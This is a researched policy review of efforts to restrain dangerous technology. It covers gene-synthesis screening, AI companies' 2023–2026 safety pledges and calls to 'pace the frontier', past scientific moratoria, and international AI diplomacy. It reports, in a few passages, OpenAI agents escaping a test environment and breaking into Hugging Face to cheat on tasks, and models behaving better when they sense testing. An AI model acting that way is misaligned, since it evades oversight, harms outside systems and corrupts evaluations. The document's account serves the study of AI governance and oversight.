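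Companies that make DNA to order face a danger more like those of advanced AI, since a customer could use their product to build a virus. In 2009, five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity to make DNA to order.

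Two tests have found serious gaps in screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants. Screening programs missed many of them. After the researchers worked with the programs' makers on a fix, the programs caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many would be dangerous.

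The repair shows what rivals can achieve when cooperating does little harm to their business. They all wanted better software, and sharing the fix took no customers from anyone. The remaining 20 percent of capacity is a harder problem, because a customer turned down by a careful company can try a careless one. When the MIT team tested suppliers, no American law required them to screen orders.

| | Do members compete? | Who checks them? | What happens to a poor performer? |
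|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Hardly at all | Engineers from INPO and other utilities | Shame, higher premiums, and a regulator that can close the plant |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes | Nobody from outside | Nothing |
| DNA suppliers | Yes | Mostly themselves | Little, where the law doesn't require screening |

### Early promises by AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Through the forum, the companies pay for safety research, compare their practices and warn each other about threats. It has no inspectors and can't penalise a member, so it is more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO.

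At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025, stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. By December 2025, the evaluation group METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies.

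A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8 to 35 percent. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises and found an average score of about 53 percent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting models from theft. These grades rest on what companies disclose, so a company with good but secret security would score lower than it deserves.

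Anthropic went further than most companies by committing in 2023 to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The decision, like Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, carried no formal penalty.

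### From a call for brakes to a call for pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading AI developers build a shared way to slow down or pause and to check that the others had done so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software.

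Anthropic conceded that pausing alone would be easier for a company, but argued that this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. A useful pause would need several well-funded companies to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. None of this existed, and no other company had yet accepted the proposal.

In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies made a similar argument in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who could directly influence their own companies' pace. John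 Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a personal comment that companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

Two events then made the issue more urgent. Over the summer, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

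On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", or deliberately slow the improvement of the best models. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of the other three top companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) agreed within a day.

The idea they agreed on was fairly loosely defined. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring models and showing that they are safe takes time and money. Amodei wanted more. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), his essay called for leading companies to adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the US and other democratic governments,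 and also for agreements with rival governments such as China's.

The most concrete proposal was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic immediately committed to this, whatever other companies did. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same.

Such access would address a weakness in earlier tests, in which outsiders usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research sells evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

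### Would inspections be enough?

Martin describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Whether assurance alone would solve the problem depends on how much a company could gain by cheating.

Suppose two companies each get 3 units if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If a company that races alone gets 2, each prefers to slow down as long as the other does. Evaluators who can confirm that both have slowed would then solve most of the problem. But if a company that races alone gets 4, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. An evaluator can expose a cheater, but the agreement will hold only if exposure lowers the cheater's payoff by more than 1 unit.

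The stock market may push the companies towards the second case. When Martin wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week after the calls for a slowdown. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale, which is some evidence that the company would accept a cost.

The AI companies' next agreement involved the government, but it carried no penalty like the one the regulator supplied in the nuclear industry. On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump at the White House. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the signers were Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company). Microsoft and Amazon, both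 members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Under the accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work, bring in independent evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start".

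None of those four parts limits how fast a company may improve its models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Within three weeks, a call to slow down had become a pledge about audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but Trump still opposed federal legislation.

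### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers got laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

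The first result appeared on 5 November, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know that they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these included time for the company to fix problems before anyone published them. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would place six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception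 and similar behaviour. METR would examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, would report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this is not what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the four assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Even Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who isn't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

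OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing capable assessors, but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The programme may still satisfy the weaker White House accord, which OpenAI cited when announcing it.

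The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted. The table compares the year's main promises and proposals with where each stood in early December.

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access at Anthropic | Six METR staff since October, with one assessment published |
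| Employee-like access at OpenAI | Agreements with four organisations, with narrower access |
| An internal safety team and an outside auditor at all six companies | Due by 31 December, with no date for the auditors to finish |
| Safety standards | Each company to have its own minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January |
| Review by a board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |
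| A limit on the pace of development | Not in the accord |

The companies had done more on measures that each could take alone than on common standards and limits, where they had done least and where one company's restraint achieves little unless its rivals match it.

### Antitrust law and the power of a few companies

An agreement to develop products more slowly could be illegal under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict output together. Amodei therefore wants the government to give leading companies waivers. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. They can both be right, because a company can hire an evaluator without consulting its rivals, whereas a joint limit on the speed of research is much riskier without official permission.

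Regulators have good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal requirement. Their engineers had met for legitimate technical discussions, but used them to hold back a technology that would have protected the public. AI companies could similarly agree on a safety standard that none of them would try to exceed.

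Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to the waivers and to the wider plan. He wrote that if AI really is the most consequential technology in history, a small group of companies with similar commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver". He argued that the plan would let a few powerful companies in one country decide how fast everyone could advance. Cohere has its own interests as a competitor of those companies, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

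Amodei's plan partly answers this objection, because it would involve the governments of several democracies as well as the companies. But the accord the companies signed involved only the American government. A waiver would be safer if it covered a few named measures, expired after a fixed time and required the companies to publish what they had agreed.

Elham Tabassi, who directs an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, is more concerned about who controls the audits. Tabassi argues that independent auditing will be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" exercise until companies settle and publish their measures. Two arrangements partly address this concern: Anthropic has no veto over METR, and Apollo Research negotiated with OpenAI the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential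 to the agreement. Still, each company chose its own evaluators and could decline to renew their access. INPO's inspectors also worked for the industry, but a plant that refused them would still have had to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The courts could provide some of the missing pressure. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the danger. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for, but it deters less when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

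A simpler objection is that Anthropic keeps building while it asks its industry to agree on when to stop, as The Next Web pointed out when the company made its June proposal. Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause only four months earlier.

Anthropic replies that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. Barrett's treaty model supports this reasoning, but every company in a race can use it to justify continuing. A conditional promise would be more convincing. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough large users of CFCs had ratified it. Similarly, an AI company could promise to accept a specific limit as soon as named rivals also accepted it and let evaluators check. If the others refused, outsiders would know which companies were preventing a slowdown.

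## What have agreements among researchers achieved?

When a dangerous technology is new, often only a few hundred researchers can build it, and they read the same journals. Several times since the 1970s, such a group has agreed not to run certain experiments. These agreements had no staff and needed no treaty, which makes them about the simplest form an alliance can take.

### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

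In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could assess the hazards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, one kind used animal tumour viruses and the other made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed".

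The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules based on each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and the most dangerous ones had to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued official guidelines in June 1976. It began to relax them in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

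Asilomar was less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), the historian Luis Campos says that participants didn't start setting guidelines until lawyers mentioned liability and leaks. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, just as the field was becoming valuable. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, opened in 1976. In 1977, a university team racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.

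### The 2012 pause on bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people confirmed to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days so that they had time to explain the benefits and governments had time to review the rules.

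The pause lasted a year, and no signer openly broke it. But journals published both teams' methods during that year, so the pause delayed new experiments without keeping the methods secret. In January 2013 the researchers themselves decided to end it, declaring that it had served its purpose and that work could resume wherever governments had settled their rules.

In 2025, thirteen years after the researchers' pause, Americans were still arguing about which experiments needed approval and who should give it. Governments had not settled these questions for long. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at its own laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the ban in 2017 and set up a review panel, which examined only a handful of projects in its first years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another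 halt until officials had written a new policy.

### Edited embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed any editing that would modify descendants (UN News, 2015). That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were among the hosts. But nobody had signed a pledge, and there was no system for checking compliance.

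In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

The scandal did not produce agreement on a formal ban. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists called for a five-year moratorium, with the support of the NIH's director, according to Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019). Other scientists opposed one. A WHO committee proposed an international registry instead. Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019) explains that funders and journals would help enforce it by rejecting unregistered work. This would pressure university scientists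 who want grants and publications much more than private clinics.

National laws have done more than the registry could. About 70 countries prohibit the practice, and China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. The norm is now also under commercial pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it promised not to create a child unless research showed the method was safe.

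### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses only one form in its proteins and only one in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune cells and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might not stop a mirror bacterium.

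In 2019 building mirror cells was an exciting research project. About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at an American workshop recommended funding it, though one participant, John Glass, later recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. The US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build the cells. Around the same time Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the dangers. In 2022 he described them to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the specialists he consulted could find one. According to Ornes, a growing group that included Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, then spent months trying to prove the worry wrong.

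Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024. They could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They opposed creating mirror bacteria, even ones designed to die outside the laboratory, because someone could later remove that safeguard. They also asked funders to refuse such work and proposed stopping anyone from making a complete mirror genome. But they wanted research on single mirror molecules to continue, since these could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

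Researchers appear to have complied so far. Some of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, to their knowledge, all work aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* found no group working on mirror bacteria in July 2026. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have helped by refusing to fund research towards mirror organisms. Britain's public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* reported in February that no major scientific body had declared one.

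During 2026 the discussion moved towards governments. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for agreed red lines and a global forum. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, with members from China, the United States, Europe and Africa, is drafting recommendations. None of this is binding yet, but there should be time, since RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published in November, puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

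Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Researchers disagree more sharply about where to stop. Adamala would stop short of making a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because she thinks a mirror organism would be fairly easy to make after that. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could produce drugs more efficiently. Researchers have therefore agreed not to make mirror organisms, which few of them still wanted to make, but disagree about mirror ribosomes, which have medical and commercial value.

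### Talking across the Cold War

Scientists on opposite sides of a conflict can also try to agree on what their governments should do. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. Participants attend as individuals, so they can try out ideas without committing their governments to them. The Soviet members needed official permission to travel, which made them less independent, but senior officials listened to some of them.

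The Pugwash conferences' influence on the 1963 test ban is easy to overstate. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", to reveal secret underground tests. By December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken up the idea and offered President Kennedy three detectors and two or three inspections a year. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the two governments settled for a treaty that didn't need the detectors because it allowed underground tests.

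The evidence is better for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and similar meetings that such defences would only make the other side build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Soviet scientists who attended the meetings with helping to change their leaders' minds. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that the United States would build the better defence, so the scientists were probably one cause among several.

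### Three agreements on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash. They began in England in October 2023 and bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help, or carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Later that year in Venice, they called for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

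Companies have since come closer to crossing those lines. Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, although people still direct the work, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. It is hard to identify a government or company that changed its plans because of the Dialogues. If the Dialogues had private influence, as Pugwash did, it may take years to become public.

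The Singapore Consensus of April 2025 is an agreement about what to study. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of leading American companies and Chinese universities, named three priorities: assessing risks, building AI systems that behave as intended, and controlling them once they are in use. They also looked for subjects on which rivals could safely share results, since an accident at one company can hurt the others. The document may have helped direct research money, but it didn't require anyone to stop or slow AI development, which is partly why so many competitors could support it.

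Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio leads about 100 experts, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The experts summarise the evidence and, by design, recommend no policies. Two weeks after the first edition appeared, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Some of the same thinking did reach regulators, because Bengio also helped draft the safety part of the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. But the EU had already passed the law that called for a code. The UN has since created its own scientific panel on AI.

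One proposal would extend this model to all global catastrophic risks. An Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, which nobody has begun to set up, would work under the UN and review research on dangers from pandemics to super-volcanoes and on how they interact. Its experts would report their disagreements instead of seeking consensus, and 90 percent of the member countries' delegates would have to endorse any policy recommendation. If 195 countries joined, any 20 could block a recommendation. A critic replied that the climate panel it imitates had failed to change the course of emissions, and that a similar body could turn other dangers into the same kind of political fight. The proposer answered that the climate panel had at least made the basic facts hard to deny.

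In September 2026, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This followed a researcher's resignation, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and a series of security incidents. But the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which many company employees had signed, may have helped make it possible.

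### Why a pause holds, and what wears it down

The cases differ in how many people could break the agreement, what they could gain by it and what they would lose.

| | Who could break it | Money at stake | Main penalty at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Little yet | Colleagues' disapproval | Held for seven months |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | Little | Colleagues' disapproval, perhaps lost grants | Held for a year |
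| Edited embryos, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Potentially large | Unclear | Broken within three years |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Little | Lost grants | Holding after two years |
| Most capable AI | A few companies | Enormous | None | No joint pause |

In a small field, people know who can do the experiment and would probably hear if someone did it. They also review one another's papers and grant applications, so a bad reputation makes it harder to publish and get funding. The pauses on recombinant DNA and bird flu research were also short. A scientist loses much less by waiting seven months for a meeting than by giving up a line of research for good.

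New entrants weaken a pause even if each is quite trustworthy. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent a year with 10 laboratories and 87 percent with 200. A single refusal can also undermine cooperation in a small field. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and others soon gave up on secrecy for a time.

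Commercial value attracts people who don't depend on their colleagues' good opinion, and it gives everyone else more to lose by delaying. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) argues that mirror bacteria are an easier case than nuclear weapons, because they seem to offer few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. Frontier AI also offers a strategic advantage, and it has an enormous commercial market.

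Researchers can't fine or imprison anyone, but funders can withhold money. Those who signed NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) promised to review the safety and security of projects before paying for them, and to check afterwards that researchers followed good practice. This gives university researchers some reason to follow safety norms, because most dangerous biology in universities still depends on grants. Withholding grants would do little to restrain the most capable AI, because companies fund that work with money from investors who expect a return.

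## How are states coordinating on AI?

Governments have stronger means of restraining AI companies than researchers or funders do. They can fine a company, keep it out of their markets, or stop others from selling it chips. Since 2023 they have tried to coordinate through summits, a network of testing institutes, the United Nations, and direct talks between the United States and China. None of these has led a country to limit how capable its companies' models may become.

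### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries signed a declaration there, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They acknowledged that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together, but took on no specific duties. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2023) called the summit a major diplomatic achievement, partly because Brazil, India and Indonesia also signed.

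The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report and Britain's AI Safety Institute. China's leaders still praise the summit, and senior officials, including Premier Li Qiang, have since called for measures to keep AI under human control. The summit may have encouraged these calls, but AI has also improved a great deal since then, which would have worried the officials anyway.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work out shared thresholds beyond which an AI system's risks would be too severe. They hoped to finish before the Paris summit in February 2025. China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign, and the Paris summit produced no thresholds.

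About 60 governments and organisations signed the Paris declaration, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, while the British government complained that the text was vague about governance and neglected national security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that governments had lost much of their interest in regulation.

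In February 2026, nearly 90 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could still sign because the declaration required so little.

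| Summit | Who signed | Who stayed out | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | A British testing institute and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Companies' safety frameworks and plans for a network of institutes |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, Britain | A fund for public-interest AI |
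| New Delhi, 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | No major AI power | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI tools |

The summit declarations gained signatures as they moved away from catastrophic risk. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that many such efforts relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The summits' most useful results have been the smaller projects that a few governments started alongside the declarations.

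### A network of government testers

The United States and Britain announced AI safety institutes at about the same time and agreed to cooperate on standards and testing, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That November, an international network launched in San Francisco without China. Its ten initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

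The network's members try to make their tests comparable. In their first joint exercise, three institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise examined AI agents working in several languages.

Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries. A national testing institute that allows one attempt will usually report that the model failed, while another country's institute that allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8^10). If both countries banned the release of any model that could do the task, the same model might be legal in one and illegal in the other. Governments need to agree on testing details such as the number of attempts before they can enforce a common limit.

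The institutes' aims have changed since then. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security instead of problems such as bias. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That aim fits awkwardly with membership in a network that might one day help other governments to regulate. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

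The narrower aim may have helped keep the United States in the network, since an American government that rejects global governance can still support better measurement. But the network can't demand access to a model or delay its release, and it has no Chinese member to test Chinese models before they come out.

An institute can still influence its own government. In November 2026 Britain's institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it was "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham published the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

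### What the United Nations has added

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, and UN members set its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they can't address the military uses that make rival governments most suspicious of each other.

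The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can work without American support, but it has no right to see unreleased models, and American companies own most of the best ones. Kenddrick Chan and Chris Alden of the London School of Economics see a risk of "hollowness" in the UN's new mechanisms.

AI was one of the main subjects at the General Assembly when it opened in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) summarised the week in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On Monday the scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control.

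In his farewell address as UN secretary-general on Tuesday, António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

The 22 countries are about a ninth of the UN's members, and neither the United States nor China led them. Either could veto a binding Security Council resolution. So far, the UN has given countries without advanced AI companies a source of expert advice and a place to object. This has some value, since an AI catastrophe would harm these countries too, but it hasn't yet changed what advanced AI companies do.

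### The United States and China

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a November 2024 agreement between US President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

US and Chinese officials met again shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

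"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for machines that surpass people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government's own text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but keeps the term "AI".

The United States and China have confirmed that they will set up an AI safety channel, though neither government presented it as a treaty. Hours before the announcement, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit between Trump and Xi as having ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the summit's new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

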